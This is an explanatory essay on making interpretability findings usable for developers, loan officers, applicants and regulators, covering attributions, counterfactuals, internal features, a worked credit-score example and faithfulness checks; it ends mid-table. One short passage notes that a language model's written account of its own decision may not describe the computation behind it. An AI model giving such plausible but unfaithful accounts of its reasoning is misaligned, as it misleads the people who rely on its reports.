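# Passing interpretability findings to developers, experts and regulators: what makes an explanation usable

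## Who needs an explanation of a model, and why

Interpretability research studies how AI models work inside and why they produce their outputs. Its findings can describe how a model represents a concept, the steps of a computation, or the reasons for a single decision. Researchers and engineers make most of these findings, but doctors, loan officers, auditors and regulators often have to act on them, as do the people whose applications or scans a model has assessed. An explanation is the form in which a finding reaches one of these readers, such as a chart, a sentence or a list of comparable cases. It is usable if it helps a given reader make a given decision better.

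If a conventional program refuses loan applicants whose debts exceed half their income, a programmer can find the line of code that sets that rule. A trained model has no such line. Its code sets out a type of calculation (multiply the inputs by certain numbers, add up the results, pass them to the next round) and a training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a large set of past examples. Two banks could run identical code on different loan records and end up with models that refuse different people. A small credit model may hold thousands of these numbers, and a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, holds billions. None of them is labelled, and a single output depends on a great many at once, so the builders can print every number in a model and still not know why it refused a given applicant.

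Some models are simple enough to understand by reading them. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) notes that scorecards and decision trees remain common in regulated lending because auditors can check them easily, though they may predict less well on complicated data. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) prefers such models where they are feasible, but points out that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. Explaining a model of that size usually requires a separate method, applied after the model is built.

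### The kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. An attribution gives each input variable, such as income, a share of the responsibility. Existing debt might account for 40% of the refusal and income for 25%. Many attributions use Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing winnings among cooperating players. Here the players are the input variables and the winnings are the model's output. To find a variable's share, the method adds it to every possible combination of the others, measures how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average. The number of combinations doubles with each additional variable, and a model with sixty variables has more than a billion billion, so tools such as SHAP estimate the values. LIME, another popular tool, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to a single case,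 and takes the shares from the simple model.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, give the example of an applicant who would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. In mathematical terms, if *x* is the applicant's data, *f* the model and *d* a measure of distance, the method looks for the nearest altered data *c* that gets a different result:

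minimise *d*(*x*, *c*) subject to *f*(*c*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

The nearest *c* depends heavily on *d*, because somebody has to decide whether a higher income is a "smaller" change than a move to another town. Without further constraints, the nearest *c* may also be something impossible, such as the same applicant ten years younger.

Past cases can also serve as explanations. For example, a lender might point to three earlier borrowers with similar finances, all of whom defaulted. A related method identifies the training examples that most influenced the output by estimating how the model's error on this case would change if each example had slightly more weight in training. These examples may not resemble the case being explained. An insurer in the study by Bhatt and colleagues wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar people, but the method kept returning a few anomalous drivers who affected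 everybody's price.

Other explanations describe what happens inside the model. An internal feature is a pattern of activity that appears to represent a concept, and a circuit is a group of components that together carry out a step of the computation. Researchers often look for internal features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to split a model's activity into many such features, only a few of which are active at once. In the loan case, they might find an internal feature that becomes active when an application mentions a lost job, and a circuit that leads from that feature to the refusal.

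Finally, a language model can give its own account of a decision in words, either when a user asks for one or as reasoning written out before the answer. For example, it might write, "The repayments would take half of her income." Such an account is easy to read, but it is another output of the model and is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the decision.

### Faithful, plausible, understandable, usable

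People can mean at least four things when they call an explanation "good". A faithful explanation accurately describes what the model computes. A plausible one convinces its reader, whether or not it is true. An understandable one makes its claims clear to the reader. A usable one leads to a better decision.

An invented case shows how far apart these are. A clerk has typed an applicant's income as 4,000 instead of 40,000, and the model has refused the loan because of that figure. A loan officer must decide whether to let the refusal stand. She might receive any of the following:

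- A printout of every multiplication behind the refusal. It is faithful, but she cannot read it, it does nothing to convince her, and she lets the refusal stand.
- A polished chart, full of decimals, which a faulty script drew from another applicant's data. She cannot tell what the bars mean. It looks like the work of specialists, though, so she believes it and lets the refusal stand. The chart is plausible and nothing more.
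- The sentence "Refused because the application arrived on a Tuesday." She understands it perfectly. It is false, she takes it for a glitch, and the refusal stands.
- A string of garbled codes from a program that has crashed. It is true of nothing, and she neither understands nor believes it, but it irritates her into opening the file, where she spots the missing zero. By the definition above, the codes were usable.

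An explanation needs certain properties to help its readers regularly, and the literature is fairly clear about which. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) treat the reader's understanding as the means by which an explanation achieves anything. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that an explanation must in most cases be faithful, but that faithfulness is not enough, since a correct explanation can be too coarse to be informative. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the actions it makes possible, and they also separate understandability from faithfulness. An accurate explanation that its reader cannot follow is unlikely to affect what the reader does.

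The main worry is an explanation that is understandable and plausible but false. If the officer had read "Refused because of high existing debts", she would have had no reason to look further. Financial institutions are now experimenting with language models that turn attributions into prose for call-centre staff and relationship managers. Evite and colleagues warn that this prose could convince its readers without matching the logic of the underlying model.

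### The chain of handovers

Langer and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred publications to find out who wants explanations and why. They sort these people into five classes, and one person can belong to several. Developers want to find bugs and verify that a system does what it should. Professional users, such as doctors, judges and loan officers, want to know how far to trust an output. People affected by a decision want it to be fair. The organisations that deploy a system want it to be lawful and accepted, and regulators want somebody to be accountable for it. Most of the publications asserted that explanations would help people achieve these aims, but only some tested this.

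A finding usually passes from one of these readers to another. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed a firm, which they call Organisation A, that explains credit models for lenders and whose procedure includes most of these steps. Data scientists train the model. Loan officers and other decision-makers then check its outputs and decide whether to override them, and the firm generates Shapley values only after that. Before launch, risk analysts review these values to see whether the model relies on the same input variables as a human would. The decision-makers can also see them. Customer-support staff can use them to tell an applicant, for example, that age accounted for 55% of the outcome. The firm hoped to eventually show applicants the explanations directly but did not yet do so.

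Information can be lost at each link, and what researchers know about a method's limits often doesn't reach product engineers. Orgad and colleagues note that many studies of language models' internals examine the prediction of a single next word, while real use involves long texts, so an engineer cannot assume that a finding carries over. Engineers may not learn of such limits. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people who work with these methods, 52.9% said they chose theirs because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

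An explanation that makes sense to an engineer can mean little to a professional user. Orgad and colleagues point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on something clinically relevant, and a map of active pixels does not answer that. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners who found that explanations they understood were unclear to their clients and project partners.

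The applicant at the end of Organisation A's chain would learn that her age counted for 55%. She cannot change her age, and the figure does not show what would have got her the loan, so she would not know what to do next.

Explanations of single cases do not readily give a regulator a picture of the whole system. Another company in the same interviews, Organisation B, used a model to detect facial expressions in videos of drivers. Its engineers could study heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output, for one video at a time. They found no useful way to combine the heatmaps across 100 million frames. No interviewee reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole.

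People who receive explanations can also give developers useful information. A doctor who complains that the explanations make no clinical sense may have found a fault that the engineers missed, but the engineers will learn of it only if somebody passes the complaint on.

### Who receives explanations in practice

The best-known study of who receives explanations, by Bhatt and colleagues, is now several years old and drew on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. The explanation-software company Fiddler Labs led around twenty of the interviews. These were with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and covered what they would want from such tools. The other thirty or so people came from some twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry.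 About half of this group were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

Their main finding was that explanations mostly served the engineers who built the models, who used them to debug a model or check it before release. Of the eight deployed uses the paper lists, five were for engineers, three were for other professionals (loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators), and none were for the people affected by the decisions. Interviewees gave several reasons why explanations rarely reached those people. Explanations often conflicted with what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in its data, and organisations hesitated to show customers something their own experts disputed. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and others risked revealing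 private data. Many organisations had also never decided what they wanted explanations for.

This was a convenience sample, and members of a body devoted to responsible AI probably cared more about explaining their models than the average company did, which makes the absence of affected people more telling. But the interviews predate the spread of chatbots, and the practice they describe may have changed.

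Newer surveys show that explanation methods are now routine, at least in finance. The most broadly based figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. Of the firms already using AI, 81% applied some method of explanation, and over half used three or more. Attribution methods were the most common, with 72% using general rankings of input variables and 64% using Shapley values. Yet 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI technologies they had, mainly because they had bought models from outside, while 34% claimed complete understanding. Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, so the company that must explain a decision is often not the one that built the model. The survey did not establish who read the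 explanations. Opacity also remains a concern, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* lists it among the top risks in a 2026 global survey of the industry.

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed fifteen language-processing practitioners and researchers between December 2023 and September 2024. All fifteen used SHAP, LIME or both, and eleven found their current explanation methods insufficient for their goals. The twenty finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed in 2025 would not consider a system unless it was accurate and complied with the law. Ease of understanding then influenced whether they trusted and used it.

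The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues comes closest to repeating the question Bhatt and colleagues asked in 2020. They asked 34 people with experience of explanation methods who their explanations were for, allowing several answers. Machine-learning researchers and practitioners again came first, at 61.8%, but half of the respondents also named experts in other fields and 29.4% named non-experts. This suggests a wider readership than Bhatt and colleagues found, but the comparison is unreliable because about 70% of the respondents were academics and the question was about intended readers, who may never have seen the explanation. In the same survey, 44.1% reported difficulty explaining results to end users, and just as many did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good. Even so, 44.1% said the methods had helped them significantly and another 32.4% said moderately.

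Only 11.8% of them had tested their explanations in a study with users. The share is similar in published research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, and its classifications matched theirs in 88% of a small sample they checked by hand. About 56% of the papers claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, and about 11% claimed to test them on people. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where tests on people are more common.

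## Choosing the reader, the decision and the form of explanation

Whether an explanation is usable depends on who is using it, so the first step is to name the reader, the decision they have to make, and what they already know. A bank might specify a loan officer with ten years in lending and no training in statistics, who must decide whether to overrule a refusal. This description rules out a diagram of the model's components, which she could not read, and a table of the model's accuracy by region, which would not help her with an individual application.

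*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) observes that many explanation methods have no stated user, so they end up making most sense to the people who build them.

### Starting from a decision

Orgad and colleagues propose making this step part of how the field judges its work. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as a safer model or a better diagnosis. They define an action as a human decision that nobody would have made without the insight. This is close to usability, but the definition of an action also covers harmful decisions, such as when an explanation leads a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis.

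They rate research separately on concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies the action, and validation, meaning whether the action does any good. A closing remark that a result "could inform safety research" scores low on both. So does a 2021 study that described parts of a language model as a memory of keys and values. Other researchers later used that idea to edit individual facts inside a model, and their methods score high on both. A study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showed that human players could learn them, also scores high. Some proposals are concrete but untested, such as procedures for checking a scientific model before anyone relies on its predictions.

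Orgad and colleagues blame incentives for the shortage of such work. Conferences accept papers for the novelty of their methods, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Many methods also require expert knowledge of a model's internals and access to its weights (the numbers set in training), which companies often keep private.

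As a remedy, they propose a checklist. Using large models and realistic data, a researcher should define a problem, identify the audience, propose a concrete action, carry it out and measure the effect. To count as successful, the method should beat ordinary alternatives such as rewording the prompt, work across different models, leave the model's other abilities intact, and produce explanations that the audience finds useful.

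Orgad and colleagues also pair audiences with kinds of output. Developers who curate training data want an analysis of individual examples, and engineers who run a model in a product want explanations of its errors. Doctors and other experts want explanations in their own field's terms. End users want a general reason in ordinary words, while auditors and policymakers want a summary of the whole system. These pairings are sensible, but the researchers did not test them.

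Not everyone agrees that research should start from a decision. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) compares the field to the glassmakers of Murano, who in 1600 were selling spectacles to people with poor sight. Galileo made a telescope from Murano glass and showed the Venetian senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI has opened similarly large questions, such as what thinking and meaning are, and that researchers should pursue them even without a practical reason. He was answering an essay by the researcher Neel Nanda in favour of "pragmatic" interpretability, some months before Orgad and colleagues published their paper.

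Orgad and colleagues read Bau as arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. They agree, call exploratory work imperative, and ask only that the field keep track of what its insights make possible. This responds to the argument from unpredictability, but not to Bau's stronger claim that some questions deserve an answer whether or not anyone acts on it. Such answers get no credit if findings are judged by the decisions they inform.

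The two positions differ little in practice, though. When a commenter objected that Galileo had been trying to settle a live scientific dispute, Bau agreed and revised his essay. He ranks research that expands human understanding highest, and his example is the same chess study that Orgad and colleagues praise. In any case, a bank or hospital that has to explain an output already has a reader with a decision to make.

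### Sorting the readers

Several schemes help identify who the readers are. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles. Creators build the system, operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are affected by the decisions, data-subjects are the people whose records were used in training, and examiners audit or investigate the system. In the paper's loan example, the operators are the staff who deal with customers, and the executors are the senior employees who set the policy those staff apply.

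A list like this helps a bank find readers it might forget. Past borrowers, for instance, never see the model's output, but one of them may want to know whether deleting her data would change how the model treats other people. The list also shows where readers' interests conflict, as when an applicant wants to know how to get a better score and the lender may worry that she will use the information to game the system.

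In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues sort people by motive instead. Developers want to test and improve a product, theorists want to understand neural networks, ethicists (a broad group that includes lawyers, journalists and politicians) want fairness and accountability, and users want to know how to act on an output. Developers and theorists mostly ask whether the system works correctly inside, so they need explanations drawn from the model's internals. Users and ethicists mostly ask whether it does the right thing, and explanations based on past cases often suit them better. Preece and colleagues admit that this may overgeneralise. Their "users" of an insurer's pricing tool include the employee who operates it, the company's director and the customers, who are unlikely to want the same explanation.

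Other role schemes have similar trouble. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) divides people into builders, breakers and consumers of models, but Suresh and colleagues point out that "consumer" could describe both a doctor and her patient. Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the doctor or the patient was the executor, since the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient accepts or declines it. Langer and colleagues relied partly on common sense to decide what each of their five classes of reader wanted.

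Suresh and colleagues argue that the underlying mistake is using people's jobs to infer what they want. They describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned by living), and it can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the social setting. For example, an applicant who knows no statistics may be the only person who knows that she paid a bill her record shows as missed.

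Readers' needs come in three layers. The top layer consists of the long-term goals of understanding and trusting a model. The middle layer consists of seven objectives: to improve the model, comply with rules, act on an output, justify an action, find out how one's data is used, learn about the subject, or contest a decision. The bottom layer consists of tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or detecting discrimination. One task can serve several objectives. For example, a loan officer might look for discrimination before acting on a refusal, while a lawyer might look for it to contest one.

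Suresh and colleagues were able to describe the readers in all 58 papers to which they applied their scheme. This shows that the scheme covers a wide range of readers, but not that explanations designed with it work better.

*Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews that give some support to the idea that job titles are a poor guide to the explanations people need. The 18 participants were professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had held more than one role. The explanations they needed differed between groups only to a limited extent. People wanted to know how a system fails as much as how it works, and they wanted access to an engineer or vendor they trusted. Some needed to understand the system well enough to explain it to somebody else. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they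 had. The participants were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees, so the results are weak evidence about what patients or loan applicants need.

### From the reader's question to a form

Knowing what question the reader has, as well as who the reader is, helps in deciding what to explain. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) matches kinds of question to the methods that can answer them. The table adapts its main pairings, with questions that a loan applicant might ask.

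| Kind of question | Example | Forms that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work? | What does the bank look for? | A ranking of input variables; a few rules that approximate the model |
| Why this output? | Why did the bank refuse me? | An attribution; the rule that covers the case; similar cases with the same output |
| Why not another output? | Why did it not approve me? | The input variables whose change would alter the output; a nearly identical case with a different output |
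| What if an input changed? | What if I earned more? | A chart of the output as one input variable changes |
| How could I get another output? | What would get me the loan? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How could I keep this output? | How far can my income fall before I lose my approval? | A rule that guarantees the output; a chart as above |

Three further kinds of question concern the training data, the meaning of the output and the model's performance. A plain description can answer these.

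To see whether the list covered real needs, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and researchers who worked on AI products at IBM. They collected 170 questions that users might ask, and 124 fitted the nine kinds. Of the other 46, they set aside 22 that made sense for only one product and drew five new forms of question from the remaining 24. The list's coverage is good, but the interviewees all worked at one company and were reporting or imagining what their users would ask.

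It is better to ask the readers themselves. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes how a design team did this with nine doctors and research nurses for a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. The team asked them what questions the AI would need to answer to be useful, then why they would ask each one and what a good answer would look like.

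Asking users why they want an explanation matters because the same question can lead to different actions. One of the IBM designers worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. If bad weather is the cause, the user can do nothing about it, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. An attribution that ranked "supplier" above "route" would not show the user whether to call.

### What people expect from an explanation

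People also bring expectations from ordinary conversation to explanations. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, final version 2019) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although experts in a model are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

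Miller's first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than* something else they had expected. He calls the actual event the fact and the expected one the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

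An explanation is easier to give when the explainer knows the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", the explainer only needs to mention the animal's six legs and can leave out its wings and eyes. But people often leave the foil unstated. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" could mean "rather than approve me", "when you approved my neighbour" or "when you approved me last year", and each needs a different answer. Miller also reports a dissenting view that some why-questions have no foil and come from curiosity.

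*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that this finding helped inspire work on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a different input that would have led to the foil, which is an alternative outcome.

Miller's second finding is that explanations are selective. A story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash can contain over 20 events and 30 causes, but people will name only one or two. They favour causes that are unusual, recent, under somebody's control or socially inappropriate. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who was killed on his way home by a teenager driving a truck under the influence of drugs, and then completed a sentence beginning "If only". Those who read that Jones had taken an unusual route tended to change the route in their answers, and those who read that he had left early tended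 to change the time. Participants asked to take the side of the teenager's family more often changed what the teenager did. A bank and an applicant may likewise pick different causes of the same refusal.

Miller adds that people find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than those that cite probabilities, and that explanation is social, since a good explainer takes into account what the listener already believes.

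These findings describe the explanations people find natural, which are not always the ones that help them decide. An auditor may need the ordinary causes that people leave out in conversation. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better if the aim is to win a person's trust, but this would replace a faithful explanation with one that is merely plausible.

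The format matters too. In 1991 the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory to explain conflicting results from experiments on graphs and tables. According to the theory, people solve a problem faster and more accurately when the format matches the task, because they do not have to mentally translate one into the other. Graphs suit tasks about patterns and relationships, and tables suit tasks that need exact values. By extension, a loan officer who wants to know how far an application fell short needs a number, and an analyst comparing refusals across ten regions needs a chart. The theory predates modern explanation methods, so a format chosen on this basis still needs to be tested with its readers.

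Whoever writes an explanation also has to choose how much to include. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, point out that completeness and brevity can conflict. They suggest that an engineer looking for a bug will insist on a faithful explanation, whereas a layperson might accept a less faithful one if it is shorter. It seems acceptable to shorten an explanation by leaving out minor causes, but not by naming the wrong one.

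### One refusal, four explanations

An invented credit model shows how these choices work in practice. It has three input variables:

score = 2 × income (in thousands of euros) − 15 × missed payments + years at current address

The bank approves anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for five years. Her score is 60 − 15 + 5 = 50, so the bank refuses her. Anyone can read the whole model and see what it computes, but there is still more than one way to explain the refusal.

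An attribution has to measure her against somebody. For a model that simply adds up its inputs, each variable's share is

weight × (her value − the comparison value)

This is also the Shapley value. Replacing an average income with hers changes the score by the same amount whatever values the other variables take, so averaging over all the combinations gives that same amount. The table gives the shares for three comparisons, with the income, missed payments and years at address for each comparison in brackets.

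| Compared with | Their score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (40, 0.4, 8) | 82 | −20 | −9 | −3 |
| The average for people of similar income (31, 0.2, 8) | 67 | −2 | −12 | −3 |
| A neighbour who got a loan (28, 0, 10) | 66 | +4 | −15 | −5 |

In the first row, low income is the main reason for her score. In the second, income hardly matters and the missed payment is the main reason. In the third, her income counts in her favour.

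All three rows are correct, but they answer different questions because the comparison group serves as the foil in a numerical explanation. Miller cites a definition by Hesslow in which every explanation relates an object to a "reference class", a set of other objects that lack the property being explained. A bank that does not state its reference class can pick whichever reason suits it. If it cites her income, she will probably accept the refusal, but if it cites the missed payment, she might check her record and find a mistake. The three answers here come from a single attribution method, though different methods can also disagree with one another.

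The first row could also mislead her about how to get the loan. A clean record would have raised her score to 65 and got her approved. But the row attributes only −9 points to her missed payment, and she is 10 points short, so she might conclude that a clean record would not have been enough. The −9 compares her with an average of 0.4 missed payments, while a clean record has none. An extra €5,000 of income would also have got her approved, with a score of exactly 60.

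The bank therefore needs more than one explanation. Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration with separate loan displays for a customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. The bank might write four explanations of this refusal.

An engineer has to decide whether the refusal points to a fault in the model. She can read the formula and wants the figures in a form she can check:

> The applicant scored 50, below the threshold of 60, with an income of €30,000, one missed payment and five years at their address. The mean across all applicants is €40,000, 0.4 missed payments and eight years, which gives a score of 82. Compared with that mean, the applicant's income lowers the score by 20 points, missed payments by 9 and years at address by 3, which together account for the 32-point gap. One missed payment lowers the score as much as €7,500 less income or 15 fewer years at an address.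 That ratio is worth checking against the repayment data.

The loan officer must decide whether to let the refusal stand. She knows lending well, so the most useful thing to tell her is where her own knowledge could add to the model's:

> The applicant scored 50 and needed 60. People on similar incomes score 67 on average, and her missed payment accounts for 12 points of the 17-point difference. Without it she would have scored 65. The model counts missed payments but has no information about the reasons for them, so you should find out what happened before you confirm the refusal.

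The applicant has to decide whether to dispute the decision, change something and apply again, or go elsewhere. Averages would not help her much:

> We refused your application because it scored 50 and we lend at 60 or above. We would have approved it if your income had been €35,000 instead of €30,000, or if you had no missed payment on your record, with everything else the same. If the missed payment is a mistake, you can tell us and we will check it.

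This leaves out a third route, ten more years at the same address, because hardly anyone would wait that long for a loan. It is also true only of the current formula. If the bank changes the weights next year, it could again refuse an applicant who has found a job at €35,000, so the letter should not read as a promise. What the law requires the bank to tell her is a separate matter.

A supervisor at the financial regulator has to decide whether the bank may go on using the model. For that she needs the rule and its wider effects:

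> The model adds 2 points per €1,000 of income and 1 per year at the current address, and subtracts 15 per missed payment. We approve applicants who score at least 60, and the average applicant scores 82. We explain each refusal by comparing the applicant with people of similar income, and we store that group's averages with each decision. The address rule lowers the scores of people who move often. We attach approval and default rates for tenants, young applicants and recent immigrants.

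The bank cannot work out those last figures from a single case and would have to collect them. They matter because, as Suresh and colleagues argue, an explanation of a loan decision is incomplete if it ignores the social conditions behind the data, such as past discrimination in lending.

Storing the averages also lets an examiner who reopens an old case get the same explanation that the system gave at the time, as Tomsett and colleagues want. If the average income among applicants rose from €40,000 to €42,000, the share for this applicant's income would go from −20 to −24, although nothing about her or the formula had changed.

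## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

The invented credit formula has only three weights, so anyone with a calculator can check an explanation of it. Real models can rarely be checked this way, and a false explanation can look exactly like a true one. Whoever makes a finding should test it before passing it on, because a loan officer or an applicant usually cannot. They can scramble the model to see whether the explanation changes, repeat the analysis under slightly different conditions, alter the part of the model that the explanation refers to, and compare the results with those of a much simpler method. An explanation that fails any of these checks should not normally be passed on, and even one that passes them all may be wrong.

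### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which are attributions shown as heatmaps. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. Once they had replaced every layer's weights, a model had lost everything it had learned. Any map that described the trained model should have changed along the way.

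Maps from two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model. A reader could easily mistake such a map for an explanation, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird". Two other methods passed: plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from gradients at one of the model's last layers.

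In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new models until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which the models could do only by memorising them. An explanation that stays the same after this change cannot depend on the real relationship between images and labels. For example, if the explanation for a CT scan stayed the same after someone retrained the model on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would not explain the scan's real diagnosis.

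Comparing attribution maps by eye is unreliable. In maps made with integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several of the model's layers. But each attribution has a sign, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against the label. When the researchers included the signs, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost at once. The check therefore needs a numerical measure of similarity that takes signs into account.

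This check tests whether an explanation changes when the model's weights change. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. It is far from sufficient, because a program that generated random maps, using the weights as the seed, would pass easily.

Findings about a model's internals need a similar test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They used a standard analysis and deliberately tested many locations in the brain without correcting for coincidences, so some locations seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper shows a similar effect in BERT, a language model, after randomising all its weights. Some of the activity inside the model still correlated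 with whether a film review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on that activity) could predict this to some extent.

A statistical correction for the number of tests removes the most obvious false findings. Others survive because a random network still passes on some information about its input, which a probe can detect. The fair comparison is therefore with the same analysis of a randomised network. A score well above chance is little evidence for an explanation if the randomised network scores as high.

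*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve equations from physics, counts a finding about a trained network only if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from a comparison group. The group for each trained network consists of five untrained networks of the same design and a set of networks trained on other equations, all put through the same analysis. The study also describes a check that is too easy, which compares a physical quantity with a copy whose values are shuffled across positions. Shuffling makes the copy jagged, while networks tend to compute smooth functions even when untrained, so every smooth quantity in the study beat its shuffled version.

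### Repeating the analysis

The next step is to run the analysis again with small changes that should not matter. LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so a second run with a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices) may give different shares. An engineer can also alter the input slightly, for example by adding €10 to an applicant's income. The explanation fails this check if it changes while the model's behaviour stays the same.

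Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared under other seeds. They concluded that such a set of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but should not be read as a complete list of what the model really uses.

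The features that do reappear seem to matter more. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each internal feature was to have a close match in another training run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. As a group, though, they covered much the same part of the model's activity each time, so they were not pure noise, but each autoencoder split that part up differently. A developer who wants to report an internal feature for lost jobs would do well to train several autoencoders first and check whether the feature reappears.

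Retraining the model raises a harder problem, because the new model may really work differently. Suppose applicants' incomes and card spending rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on spending. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and spending first for the other, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking must put one of the two ahead. No ranking can do all three, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general case. A bank could give up completeness and report that the model relied on "income or spending", without ranking them.

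Stability says nothing about truth. An edge detector returns the same outline every time, and it is still no explanation of the classifier.

### Intervening on the named part

If an explanation names a part of the model, the most direct check is to change that part. Orgad and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the change has the predicted effect and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. For example, if a researcher believes she has found the component that compares two items when a language model sorts a list, she should be able to make those items swap places by altering that component.

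Testing an explanation also requires measuring unrelated behaviour, which is easy to forget. In the loan case, suppose an engineer switches off the internal feature for lost jobs and a refusal turns into an approval. With the feature still off, she should also try applications that mention no lost job and measure the model's accuracy on other tasks. If those outputs change too, the feature does something more general, and "refused because of a lost job" is the wrong description. Orgad and colleagues add that the named component should explain the behaviour better than other candidates.

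An intervention can mislead whether or not it produces the predicted change. If nothing happens, the component may still have been in use, because large networks often contain several routes to the same output and another can take over when one is blocked. If the predicted change happens, other explanations may predict it equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Some interventions also activate a route that the model does not normally use. More targeted interventions narrow the possibilities, but a single successful intervention is weak evidence that an explanation is the only one that fits.

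### Comparing with something simpler

A good score is little evidence for an explanation until someone has tested whether the same score can be reached without the finding. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept a key part of each autoencoder at or close to its random starting values and trained the rest normally. They did this for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3, then compared the results with fully trained autoencoders on four standard measures.

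| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well the internal features reproduce the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or programs can interpret the internal features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few internal features identify a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well edits to internal features change only the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

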